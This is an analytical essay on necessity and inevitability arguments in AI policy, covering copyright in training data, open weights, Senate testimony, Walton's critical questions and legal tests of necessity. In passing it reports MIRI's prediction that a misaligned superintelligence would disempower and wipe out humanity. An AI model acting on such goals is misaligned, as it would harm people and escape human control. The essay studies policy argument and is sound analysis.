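# Evaluating arguments from technological necessity in AI debates

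## What an argument from technological necessity is

In an argument from technological necessity, someone claims that progress requires X and concludes that whatever constrains X must give way. The constraint can be a law, a social norm, a contract or a company's voluntary promise. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), X has usually been copyrighted works to train on, release without lengthy safety testing, speed against a rival, or the open publication of finished models.

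OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told a House of Lords committee that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. Examples from the other three debates come from US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, which Leach (2026) analysed in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so as not to hinder innovation. A general duty to test models before release would probably count as regulating the technology itself. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted senators to balance worries about security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked that no new law stop innovation by small companies, researchers and "open source models". Only OpenAI's statement to the Lords is an outright claim of impossibility.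 The Senate witnesses made milder claims and left their listeners to supply the premise that a constraint would cause the harm they wanted to avoid.

### The things in dispute

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, the training data, and a program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make later predictions more accurate. Much of this text comes from the web, and much of that web text is under copyright. Developers then adjust the weights further so that the model follows instructions and works through long problems.

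What a model learns in training is stored in a file of weights. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the file, which is known as releasing open weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the company cannot withdraw it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "frontier" has become almost a term of art for large general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini. His team runs dangerous-capability evaluations on these models, in which staff look for powerful abilities that may be emerging, forecast when others will arrive, and plan how to manage the risk. For instance, a tester might check whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. This work takes time and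 can delay a product if it is done before release.

### Four forms of the claim

An *impossibility claim* is the claim that nobody can reach the goal without X. It is true only if the goal stays fixed and X has no substitute, meaning another way to reach the same goal with less X or none. The wording of the goal matters because a speaker can shift between "today's leading models" and "useful models", and the first is a much harder target.

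A *cost claim* is the weaker claim that without X, people will reach the goal later, at greater expense or less well. Such claims are nearly always true to some degree, because hardly anyone campaigns against a constraint that imposes no burden. Anyone making a cost claim therefore also needs to estimate, at least roughly, how large the burden is and compare it with whatever the constraint protects.

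A *rivalry claim* is the claim that restraint is pointless or dangerous because a competitor will not show it. For the claim to hold, the competitor must be able to get X and must intend to pursue it whatever we do, rather than because we are pursuing it. The constraint must also slow us enough to change who gets X first, and the competitor's lead must do more harm than the constraint prevents.

An *inevitability claim* is the claim that a technology will come whatever anyone decides. It is true only if no combination of governments, companies and voters could stop the technology, including those who control the money and the machines. Even if the claim is true, it implies nothing about any particular constraint without a further premise, either that the timing and manner of the technology's arrival do not matter or that sooner is better.

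Speakers shift from one form of the argument to another, often without noticing. A company may say that something is impossible and, when challenged, argue only that it would be too expensive. A witness may call a technology unstoppable but mean that China will build it.

### Determinism and the reply to it

The inevitability claim has an academic precursor, technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which technology develops by its own internal logic and determines social change, from a weak version, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum has the greater influence. Some writers from the 1960s to the 1980s came close to the strong version. Lewis Mumford wrote of people as cogs in "the Machine", and Jacques Ellul wrote of people giving way under pressure to the demands of *la technique*.

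A later generation, the social constructivists, studied how particular inventions came about. They found people with competing ideas and interests, many dead ends, and no evidence that the bicycle had to look the way it does. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that by the time he started a doctorate on the subject, scholars used "determinism" to criticize others' views, and nobody admitted to being a determinist.

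Dafoe thinks both camps are right at their own scale. Scholars tend to find choice when they study decisions at close range and pattern when they study centuries. In his view, competition connects the two. Jedlička uses an old metaphor in which technology merely opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through", because once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must adopt it or fall behind.

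Dafoe's example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. In his account, the regime gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and the country lived largely without firearms for some 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and cannon, and within a generation Japan was industrialising as fast as it could. The story can be read equally as proof that restraint fails or as a case of restraint lasting two centuries, for as long as outsiders left the country alone. Either way, the outcome depended on what rivals did, so a determinist of Dafoe's kind is making a claim about rivalry, which can be checked case by case. Dafoe also grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

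### The technology tree

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate the whole economy, take a much bolder position. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can delay the water, but it still reaches the valley floor.

They start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions, as the telescope depends on ground lenses. They argue that nobody designed this "tech tree" and that people discover its branches more than they choose them. As evidence, they note that inventors who know nothing of each other often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Isolated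 societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. The Spaniards who reached Mexico in 1519 found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and professional soldiers in a civilisation that had developed apart from theirs for over 10,000 years. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and the essay estimates that enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020.

One objection is that societies have rejected some technologies. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and dams can replace it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, and many countries built them. In the 1990s the US government tried to contain strong encryption and gave up within five years. They accept human cloning as an apparent counterexample but consider it weak evidence, since any competitive advantage from it would take decades to appear. This leaves a narrower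 thesis, that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They think AI that replaces workers outright is such a technology, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no person present.

Barnett and colleagues also grant, in passing, that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology of this kind. That concession covers most of what matters for policy, because licences for training data, tests before release and limits on publishing weights are all delays or regulations, and none requires giving up AI. A reader could accept every historical claim in the essay and still support all of these constraints. The argument against delay therefore depends on the essay's last step, that automation will bring medical cures and abundance on such a scale that sooner is better. This is a claim about how much people would lose by waiting,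 and the essay gives it a couple of paragraphs and no figures.

### Replies to Mechanize

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of another AI company, disputes the history by pointing out that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and built long, straight, paved roads, yet never used a cart. Evidently, people can go centuries without adopting a useful technology that is available to them. The example is good evidence against the claim that inventions appear almost by themselves once the conditions are right. It is weaker evidence against the narrower thesis about competitive pressure, because the Maya and the Aztecs faced no rival that used carts until the Spanish came.

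Drago's better objection is to the narrowing itself. If every technology that people held back counts as not decisive, and every technology that spread counts as decisive, then no history could refute the thesis. Barnett and his co-authors could answer this by saying in advance how large and how quick an advantage must be to count as decisive, but they do not. Drago also draws a counterexample from energy, a field they use themselves. Wind and solar power could not compete with fossil fuels for a long time, but governments and investors funded them until they could. "There is no substitute" was true only until people deliberately changed that.

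Others object to how the essay treats coordination and delay. Jan Kulveit faults it for ruling out that humanity could get better at acting together. In the comments on that post, one person notes that China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, despite enormous incentives to copy it. The monopoly eventually ended, so the example supports only the claim that a technology can be delayed for a long time. Another commenter argues that how an outcome comes about matters, since a car can stop by braking or by hitting a wall.

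*On Inevitability* (2026) proposes replacing "inevitable" with "inevitable within *n* years", since over a million years almost anything will happen. For small *n* the claim looks doubtful, because so few companies are building the technology. The essay counts only two at the frontier, both in the same city, spending hundreds of billions of dollars and drawing on a set of researchers so small that they keep moving between employers. The count is too low, as it leaves out Google, but the point holds with three companies or five. There are also few suppliers. Leach quotes a 2023 article by Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, who found that nearly every AI start-up and research lab runs on the computing infrastructure of Microsoft, Amazon or Google. A government that wanted to slow frontier development would therefore have few companies to deal with.

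But Dafoe observes in the 80,000 Hours interview that as computing gets cheaper, more people can afford to experiment, until a doctoral student can stumble on what once took a large laboratory. Concentration is therefore evidence against inevitability over the next several years, but only weak evidence against it over the next several decades. Most of the constraints now in dispute concern the next several years.

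Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help bring it about. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, distinguish people who believe AI will certainly transform society from those who believe it probably will, and argue that such beliefs create pressure to develop it first. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which depositors who expect the bank to fail make it fail. It is the standard example of what the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy. Nobody in this exchange has measured how large the effect is for AI, but it is a reason to be careful with forecasts from people whose business depends on others believing them.

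### Inevitability in the Senate

Scholars had already studied how citizens come to regard a technology as unavoidable. Dotson (2015), for example, examined "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should not have to ask permission first. Leach looked for such beliefs among legislators, using six "Oversight of AI" hearings before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, marked passages of one to six lines, and grouped the passages by the shared understandings of AI that came up in them. The three themes were that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that AI is inevitable, and that American AI companies advance American values.

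Dally appealed to inevitability when he told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because algorithms are public and software crosses borders at the press of a button. Nvidia's chips can't be sent that way. Senator Cory Booker used the genie image too. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the moment to a gold rush. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two witnesses at that hearing, had signed a public letter asking for such a pause. Altman never called AI inevitable outright, but Leach infers that he assumed it, because he offered a choice between giving society time to adjust and building a powerful system in secret.

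Leach also notices that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable and, in the same hearings, as so fragile that heavy regulation would stall it. Both descriptions can be true if AI is unstoppable worldwide but fragile in the United States. In that case, the witnesses are making a rivalry claim and need to give evidence about the rivals.

The study documents that people at the hearings talked this way. It doesn't show how often they did, because Leach presents chosen examples without counts and reports no second coder who might have sorted the passages differently. It also cannot establish that senators got the idea from industry, although Leach writes of senators taking up industry's understandings. In the genie example, the order is the reverse of what that would require, since Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Nor can an analysis of testimony settle whether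 AI is inevitable.

### Necessity on the side of restriction

People who want tighter constraints also argue from necessity. One example is the claim that safety requires closed weights. Here the goal is safety, X is keeping the weights private, and a developer's freedom to publish must give way. Someone who says this may mean that no open release can ever be safe, or only that open release makes misuse somewhat easier. The evidence needed for these two claims differs as much as it does in the copyright case.

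In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three manifestos, one each from people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, people who want to accelerate AI, and critics of AI's present harms. They conclude that all three treat AI's path as largely fixed, which narrows the policies anyone will consider. The manifestos fit this conclusion unevenly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, representing the first group, predicts that a misaligned superintelligence would "disempower and wipe out humanity", yet it calls for an "off switch" and international limits, which make sense only if people still have a choice.

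*On Inevitability* denies that superintelligence must come, but it also makes a necessity argument. It claims that human powerlessness in a world where machines do all the work is "a problem that has no solution", and concludes that the only option is to prevent superintelligence. This is an impossibility claim, so a workable institution that protected people who had lost their economic bargaining power would count against it, just as a leading model trained without copyrighted text would count against what OpenAI told the Lords.

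## Writing the argument out premise by premise

People rarely state a necessity argument in full, so the first step in judging one is to write down the four claims its conclusion depends on.

1. Goal G is worth having.
2. Nobody can reach G without X.
3. Constraint C really blocks X.
4. Losing or delaying G would be worse than losing what C protects.

Therefore, C must give way.

The argument fails if any of the four premises is false. If the first is false, G is not worth having. A gang that sends fraudulent emails may need stolen address lists, but that is no reason to legalise stealing them. If the second is false, people can keep the constraint and reach G another way. If the third is false, removing the constraint achieves nothing, because it was not what stood in the way. Even if the first three are true, the conclusion can be false. Doctors could answer some questions about a disease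 only by infecting people who have not agreed to it. The answers would be valuable, and the rule of consent prevents the experiments, but hardly anyone accepts the fourth premise, so hardly anyone wants to abolish the rule.

An argument that C would only delay G or make it more expensive has the same form, but its second premise is weaker. The fourth premise must then compare what C protects with the delay or expense alone, which is usually much smaller than the whole value of G.

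### Necessary and sufficient conditions

X is necessary for G if G cannot happen without X. X is sufficient for G if X guarantees G. Douglas Walton illustrates the difference with two examples in *Goal-Based Reasoning for Argumentation*. Paying tuition is necessary for graduating, but a student who pays can still fail. Swatting a mosquito is sufficient to kill it, but the mosquito could have died some other way.

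Premise 2 is only about necessity. It predicts what will happen if the constraint stays, not what will happen if it is removed. Even if AI companies will not build in Britain under its present copyright law, they might not build there under a different one either, since they may also want cheaper electricity. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK government said it was uncertain how far copyright reform would secure significant AI investment and how much the country would gain from that investment.

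A little arithmetic shows where both kinds of condition enter. Let *V* be the value of reaching G and *L* the loss of what C protects. Let *p*₁ be the chance of reaching G if the constraint goes, and *p*₀ the chance if it stays. On these terms, removing the constraint is worth it only if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *L*.

A speaker who claims that success is impossible with the constraint in place sets *p*₀ at zero. If the speaker then weighs all of *V* against *L*, they also set *p*₁ at one, usually without saying so. If removing the constraint would only raise the chance of success from 60 to 70 percent, just a tenth of *V* counts in favour of removing it.

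### Walton's critical questions

Walton reduces goal-directed reasoning to a short pattern: I have a goal, this action is a means to it, so I ought to take the action. He calls one of Aristotle's examples "breathless": I should make something good, a house is something good, and at once I make a house. To slow such reasoning down, Walton attaches a list of critical questions to the pattern. The argument creates a presumption in favour of acting, which lapses if its defender cannot answer the questions. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing what AI agents commit themselves to, describes Walton's approach as "pre-packaged cross-examination" and counts about sixty argument patterns, each with its own questions.

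*Justifying Practical Reasoning*, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, sets out Walton's version for necessary means, with four questions. In a necessity argument about AI, the action is removing the constraint, and the questions correspond to the premises as follows.

| Walton's question | Premise it tests | Put to the copyright argument |
|---|---|---|
| Are there other ways to reach the goal? | 2 and 3 | Could developers train on other text, or buy licences for this text? |
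| Is the action possible? | 3 | If Parliament changed the law, would something else still keep developers from using the works? |
| Are there other goals to consider? | 4 | Does the country also want authors to earn a living? |
| What else would the action bring about? | 4 | Would people write less if nobody had to pay for training on their work? |

The question about other ways covers two premises because someone can get round the obstacle either by using a substitute for X or by getting X while the constraint stays in force, for example through a licence. Atkinson and colleagues also point out that the version for necessary means is a special case, in which the speaker has already answered "no" to this question. Anyone who calls X necessary is therefore reporting the result of a search for alternatives, and it is fair to ask who searched and how thoroughly.

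None of the four questions tests premise 1. Walton's pattern starts from a goal the reasoner already has, and the reasoner is also the one who acts. In AI policy, though, usually a company has the goal and a legislature has to give something up. So premise 1 has to mean that G is worth having for the people who would bear the loss. Atkinson and colleagues partly supply the missing test by expanding the list to sixteen questions, including whether the goal promotes the value the speaker has in mind and whether that value is legitimate.

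Christoph Lumer makes a more basic complaint in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, which works through the pattern for practical reasoning in detail. He argues that the patterns lack foundations in a theory of knowledge and are neither effective nor truly justified. The complaint has some force here because the list prompts a critic to ask about alternatives but sets no standard for the reply. A company that names one hopeless alternative has formally replied. The standard of proof that determines how strong the reply must be has to come from somewhere else.

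### Fixing the goal

Whether premise 2 is true depends on what G is, because a broader goal can be achieved in more ways. Atkinson and colleagues give the example of a traveller in Liverpool who plans to catch the 2.30 train to London, where a friend is about to leave for Australia. If the goal is to be in London by 4.30, the alternatives are other ways of getting there, such as driving. If the goal is to see the friend, the traveller can skip London and drive to Heathrow. If the goal is to honour the friendship, a telephone call and an apology may be enough.

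The same happens with AI. There may be few ways to build a model as good as the best on the market, but there are many ways to build software that helps a hospital summarise its records. A narrow goal makes premise 2 easier to defend but premise 4 harder, because people lose less if a narrow goal is missed. Some speakers avoid this problem by using a narrow goal for premise 2 and a broad one for premise 4. They argue that the very best models need the text, then weigh copyright against cures for disease, as if only the very best models could contribute to those cures.

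To prevent this, it helps to specify which capability is meant, by what date, at what price and for whom before testing premise 2, because each of these details can reverse the answer. In 2026, matching the best model of 2023 is far easier than matching the current best. A licence fee that would ruin a start-up might be trivial for Google. Even if nobody in Britain can build something, somebody in Texas could build it next month and sell it in Britain.

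### OpenAI's evidence to the House of Lords

OpenAI made the best-known necessity claim in the copyright debate in its *written evidence (LLM0113)* of 5 December 2023 to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. The committee had asked OpenAI to explain its position on copyrighted works in training data and what options there were for building models without them.

OpenAI began its reply by listing three sources of data: publicly available material on the internet, material licensed from others, and material from its users and human trainers. It then said that copyright covers virtually every sort of human expression, including forum posts and scraps of code, so it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". OpenAI added that training only on public-domain books and drawings (those that copyright no longer protects or never did)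 from more than a century ago might make an interesting experiment, but would not produce systems that meet the needs of today's citizens.

Set against the four premises, the evidence looks like this.

1. Systems that meet the needs of today's citizens are worth having. OpenAI plainly believed this.
2. Nobody can build them without copyrighted works. OpenAI wrote this about "today's leading" models, and then wrote something different about citizens' needs.
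3. Copyright law stops developers from using those works. OpenAI denied it. In its view, "copyright law does not forbid training".
4. Doing without the systems would be worse than weakening copyright. OpenAI did not argue this.

The passage also lacks a conclusion, because OpenAI did not ask the Lords to change the law in this part of its evidence. It is best read as a warning about what would follow if a court or Parliament decided that training does require permission.

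The second premise has the most problems. The goal shifts from matching the leading models in one sentence to meeting citizens' needs in the next, and a model could meet those needs without matching the leaders. OpenAI also considered only two cases, training on everything and training on century-old books, and a great deal of text lies in between. US federal documents are in the public domain from the day officials write them. Wikipedia is under copyright, but its licence lets anyone reuse it on certain conditions. Publishers sell licences, and OpenAI mentioned a deal with the Associated Press a few lines later. Experiments would have to show whether a model trained entirely on these kinds of text could keep up with the leaders.

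Much of the trouble comes from the word "copyrighted". A developer who pays for every article still uses copyrighted materials. OpenAI's sentence can therefore be true, and almost has to be for the reason it gave, without showing that anyone needs to train on works without permission. The committee had asked about "copyrighted data", and OpenAI answered in the same terms. But the committee had also asked for options, and OpenAI chose the weakest one to reject.

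A stronger version of the argument would claim that nobody can match the leading models using only public-domain text, openly licensed text and all the text that developers could realistically buy. Whether that is true depends on whether licences are available at the necessary scale, so this version relies on premise 3. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) heard opposing views on licensing. The Copyright Licensing Agency called the existing collective licences practical, while the IP Federation thought licensing "not feasible for large scale AI".

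In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California argued that necessity itself undermines premise 3. He wrote that if copyrighted works are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them. Meta expected its generative AI to earn at least $460 billion over ten years. On this view, copyright puts a price on X but does not block it. Authors Alliance replied in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) that the cost and logistics of licensing might be prohibitive.

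The facts in the judge's order give that reply some support. Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Then Meta found that publishers mostly did not hold the right to license books for AI training. Individual authors held it, and no organisation existed to license on their behalf. Meta first had to find someone entitled to sell, and a bigger budget would solve only part of that problem. But this evidence covers only books at one moment, in a market that the UK government described in 2026 as still growing. It better supports the claim that licensing is difficult and slow than the claim that it is impossible.

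### Common shifts of meaning

Others changed OpenAI's words when they reported them. *OpenAI says 'impossible' to train AI models without copyrighted materials* (Krupa, 2024) reported that OpenAI could not train "its artificial intelligence models" without such works, omitting the qualifier "today's leading". Tech.co's *OpenAI* article interpreted OpenAI as suggesting that it should have the works free because its business would otherwise collapse, though OpenAI had written neither. The Lords committee merged the two key sentences and left out the century-old books, which turned OpenAI's remark about a training set of only very old works into one about any model trained without copyrighted works.

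The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, told the committee that infringing copyright was not "a necessary precondition for developing successful AI". His statement and OpenAI's could both be true, because they differ in the goal and in what is said to be necessary for it. The minister spoke of "successful" AI, a lower bar than OpenAI's "leading", and of infringing copyright, which is different from using copyrighted works.

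Three other shifts are common enough to look for in any necessity argument. OpenAI made two of them in 2025, and its readers could easily make the third themselves. By then the UK government was proposing to let developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. OpenAI wanted a broader exception with no opt-out, and its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) stated the conclusion missing from its evidence to the Lords, that a broad exception was "necessary to drive AI innovation and investment in the UK". The goal had changed again, from good models to British investment.

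The first shift is from drawbacks to impossibility. In its detailed answers, OpenAI plausibly predicted that an opt-out would add compliance costs, slow updates and perhaps leave Britain with less capable models. In the summary at the front, it claimed that investment in AI infrastructure is "only possible" where laws clearly support research and development.

An argument can also shift from what "our firm" needs to what "progress" needs. OpenAI argued that under an easy opt-out only the wealthiest and most data-rich technology companies could get what they need to train advanced models, at the expense of challengers "like OpenAI". If so, somebody would still train advanced models, and the rule would decide who did. That matters for competition, but competition is a different goal from having the technology at all. Sixteen days later, OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would be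 as good as finished if Chinese developers could use data without limits while American companies lacked fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) reproduces the passage in *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy*. Here OpenAI equates the interests of a handful of companies with those of a nation. The argument is now about national rivalry, and it needs evidence about China.

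The last step is from "this rule" to "any rule", and OpenAI did not take it. It objected to one opt-out design, partly because no technical standard existed for it. In the same response, it accepts several other rules, including a duty to train only on lawfully obtained copies and to take reasonable steps against infringing outputs. Citing OpenAI to show that AI cannot survive copyright regulation goes well beyond what OpenAI argued. People who want tighter rules also overreach. According to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze*, the Lords committee wrote in March 2026 that Britain must choose between AI built on licences and tacit acceptance of large-scale unlicensed use. An exception with a workable opt-out fits neither description well.

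### Turning the argument round

An opponent can also accept premise 2 and use it to reach the opposite conclusion. If there is no G without X, people who insist on G must accept X and people who refuse X must give up G, but the premise gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Macagno and Walton (2018), in *Practical Reasoning Arguments*, make this part of the method. When an action is the only means to a goal, the person deciding has to compare taking the action with going without the goal. They borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Blowing up a house would kill a fly, but the damage is reason enough to put up with the fly, even when there is no other way to get rid of it. Giving up the goal is easy to justify here because killing the fly matters little. When G is a cure for a disease, an opponent who would give it up has to show that what C protects is worth more than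 the cure.

Few people in the copyright debate go that far. The Lords committee accepted that language models may be of immense value and held that this "does not warrant the violation of copyright law". The committee therefore rejected premise 4, but it also recommended large licensed datasets, so it evidently hoped to have the models as well. The essay *On Inevitability* does go that far, since it would forgo superintelligence altogether.

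The Society of Authors told the Lords that AI systems "would simply collapse" without creators' works, a claim at least as strong as any OpenAI made. The Society used premise 2 to argue that technology firms should pay, while OpenAI used it to warn against restricting training. Neither had much reason to look for a substitute for creators' works, so their agreement is poor evidence that none exists.

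## How courts and regulators test a claim of necessity

Once someone has written out the premises, the second step is to decide who must prove them and to what standard. When there is little evidence, that decision can settle the dispute. Suppose nobody has built a leading model without copyrighted text, and nobody has shown that it can't be done. The company loses if it has to prove that it needs the text, but wins if authors have to prove that it could manage without it.

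How strict to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *q* be the probability that X really is necessary for G, and as before let *V* be the value of G and *L* the loss of what the constraint protects. If X is necessary, lifting the constraint gains *V*. If it isn't, people reach G anyway and lifting the constraint gains nothing. Assuming that G is certain once the constraint goes, lifting it is worthwhile only if

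*q* × *V* > *L*, or *q* > *L*/*V*.

A claim with a 20 percent chance of being true is good enough when *L* is a tenth of *V*, but the chance must be above 90 percent when *L* is nine-tenths of *V*. Judges rarely calculate like this, but they have ruled on many claims of necessity, and some of their methods are worth borrowing.

### Proportionality

Courts in Germany, Canada, the European Union and many other places use a proportionality test when a government limits somebody's rights. The test has four parts, which judges usually consider in order. For example, a government might forbid companies to publish the weights of their most capable models so that criminals can't use them.

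1. The aim has to be legitimate. Preventing crime is legitimate, but shielding one company from competition would not be.
2. The measure has to be suitable, meaning that it helps at least somewhat. If criminals can download an equally capable model from another country, the ban may achieve nothing.
3. There must be no less restrictive alternative. Perhaps a few months' delay, or tests before publication, would prevent as much crime.
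4. The gain has to outweigh the loss. Even the mildest measure that works can do more harm than good.

A measure must pass every part of the test. Judges compare values last, after they have dealt with the facts about means and alternatives, whereas people in policy debates tend to start by comparing values.

The four parts correspond to the premises of a necessity argument. The first tests whether the goal is worth having, the second whether the constraint really stands in the way, the third whether a substitute exists, and the fourth whether the goal is worth the sacrifice. In AI debates the measure being tested is often the removal of a rule, but that also takes something away from somebody. This suggests that, as a starting point, whoever wants to impose a loss on others bears the burden of justifying it. A developer who wants to train on novels without permission would have to justify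 that to novelists, and a government that bans open weights would have to justify the ban to developers and the people who use their models.

### Alternatives in trade law

In 1990 Korea began requiring small butchers to choose between selling Korean beef and selling imported beef. By 1998 about 45,000 shops sold Korean beef and about 5,000 sold imported beef. Korea defended the system as necessary to stop butchers from passing off cheaper foreign beef as Korean. World trade rules allow measures "necessary" to enforce a law against deception, but in *Korea – Measures Affecting Imports of Fresh, Chilled and Frozen Beef* (2000), the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against Korea.

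The judges described a range of meanings for "necessary", from "making a contribution to" to "indispensable", and held that the treaty's meaning is much closer to "indispensable". A measure that is less than indispensable can still pass, depending on how much it contributes, how far it restricts trade and how important the interest it protects is. Judges should accept a measure as necessary more readily when the interest is more vital. The inequality above implies the same, because a larger *V* lowers the probability a claimant has to reach.

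Korea had to show that no milder measure was "reasonably available", and it made three arguments that also turn up in AI debates.

Korea used ordinary inspections, records and fines to catch fraud in sales of pork and seafood, and in restaurants, where about 45 percent of imported beef was sold. It argued that its treatment of other foods was irrelevant, but the judges thought these practices suggested that the same methods could work in butchers' shops. By the same reasoning, a company that says it cannot license text should explain how it was able to buy the licences it already has.

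Korea also argued that an alternative had to guarantee its chosen level of enforcement, which it described as eliminating fraud. The judges accepted that each country chooses its own level, but they doubted that Korea had really chosen to eliminate the fraud, since that would probably have required banning imports altogether. They assumed that Korea wanted to reduce fraud considerably, which ordinary policing could do.

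Finally, Korea said it lacked the officers to watch thousands of shops around the clock. The judges replied that well-targeted checks would be enough, and that Korea's system saved public money by shifting the cost of enforcement onto importers. An alternative can therefore be reasonably available even if it costs the claimant more. The panel that first heard the case accepted that an alternative could be so expensive or technically difficult that it would be an unreasonable burden, but Korea would have had to prove that.

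Regan (2007) argues that the Appellate Body has never done the weighing it describes. In Regan's reading, it has decided every case by the principle that countries choose their own level of protection, which is logically inconsistent with judging a measure by its costs and benefits. If so, whoever sets the goal largely determines whether a measure counts as necessary. A developer who may define the goal as "the best model in the world" can rule out nearly every substitute. The beef case offers a partial remedy, because the judges inferred Korea's real goal from its actions.

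### Personal data and AI models

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies a necessity test to AI directly. Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal ground. Developers who collect posts and photographs from the web can hardly ask everyone for consent, so they often rely on the ground of "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how to apply this ground to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

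A developer has to pass a three-step test. First, its interest must be lawful, precisely stated, and "real and present, not speculative". Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify, but a vague hope that AI will one day cure diseases probably would not. Second, the processing must be necessary, meaning that it serves the purpose and no less intrusive way of achieving it exists. If a model that involves no personal data would achieve the purpose, using personal data is unnecessary. Third, the developer's interest must be weighed against those of the people whose data it uses.

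The second step also covers quantity. A developer who shows that a chatbot needs some personal data must still justify the amount, and IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* describes this as a high bar. The answer can also differ between developers. A social network that wants to train on its users' posts could ask those users first, while a company that scrapes other people's websites has no easy way to reach the people who wrote them.

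Standards of necessity differ on how good an alternative must be. In its main text, the EDPB refers to alternatives that would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". A footnote quotes a standard that is much harder for the developer to meet. Advocate General Poiares Maduro, advising the EU's Court of Justice in 2008 on Germany's central register of foreign residents, wrote that an alternative need only "be able to perform adequately". A model trained on half as much personal data that scores slightly worse on tests would not count as an alternative under the first standard, but may well count under Maduro's. A regulator would probably follow the main text, because the Court does not have to follow an advocate general and the German case was about a government database. In a policy debate, neither standard applies automatically, and people who disagree about whether a substitute exists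 may be using different standards.

The developer has to do this analysis and document it, and regulators check it. If the developer fails, regulators choose a response appropriate and proportionate to the case. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say expressly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. The proposal kept the necessity and weighing steps, so developers would still have to justify the data they collect.

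### Fair use and the software cases

American courts consider whether copying was necessary as part of fair use, because copyright law has no separate necessity test. When someone who copied without permission pleads fair use, the judge considers at least four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Necessity is relevant mainly to the purpose and the amount.

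Two software cases encouraged AI developers. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade had copied Sega's code to learn how to make games it could sell for Sega's console, and an appeals court ruled that this was fair use. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), Google had copied part of the code of the Java programming language for its Android phones so that programmers could keep using commands they knew, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was also fair use.

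Accolade and Google needed the code they copied in different senses. Accolade could hardly have made compatible games without learning how the console worked. Google could have invented its own commands, and Sag (2025) points out in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that other smartphones ran without the code Google copied. Google's copying was necessary only for a narrower goal, making a phone that Java programmers could write for straight away. A court that accepts this goal has largely accepted the claim of necessity.

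### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Its editors add headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built an AI search engine to compete with Westlaw and asked for a licence to use its content. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. To train its AI, Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from a company called LegalEase, whose writers had used thousands of headnotes to frame legal questions.

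In February 2025, the trial judge in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.* ruled against Ross on fair use, after declining to do so in 2023 (Bibas, 2025). He put the burden of proof on Ross because fair use is a defence. The software cases did not help Ross, partly because copying in those cases had been "necessary for competitors to innovate", whereas Ross could have created everything it needed or paid LegalEase to do so. Ross also failed to show that its copying would not harm the potential market for AI training data.

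Ross could not lawfully use the headnotes because they were copyrighted and it had been refused a licence. But its claim of necessity failed because it could have built its search engine without them.

Bibas allowed an early appeal on originality and fair use and acknowledged that both questions were "hard under existing precedent", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026). Outside supporters of Ross argued in the *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025) that the ruling undermined competition and innovation.

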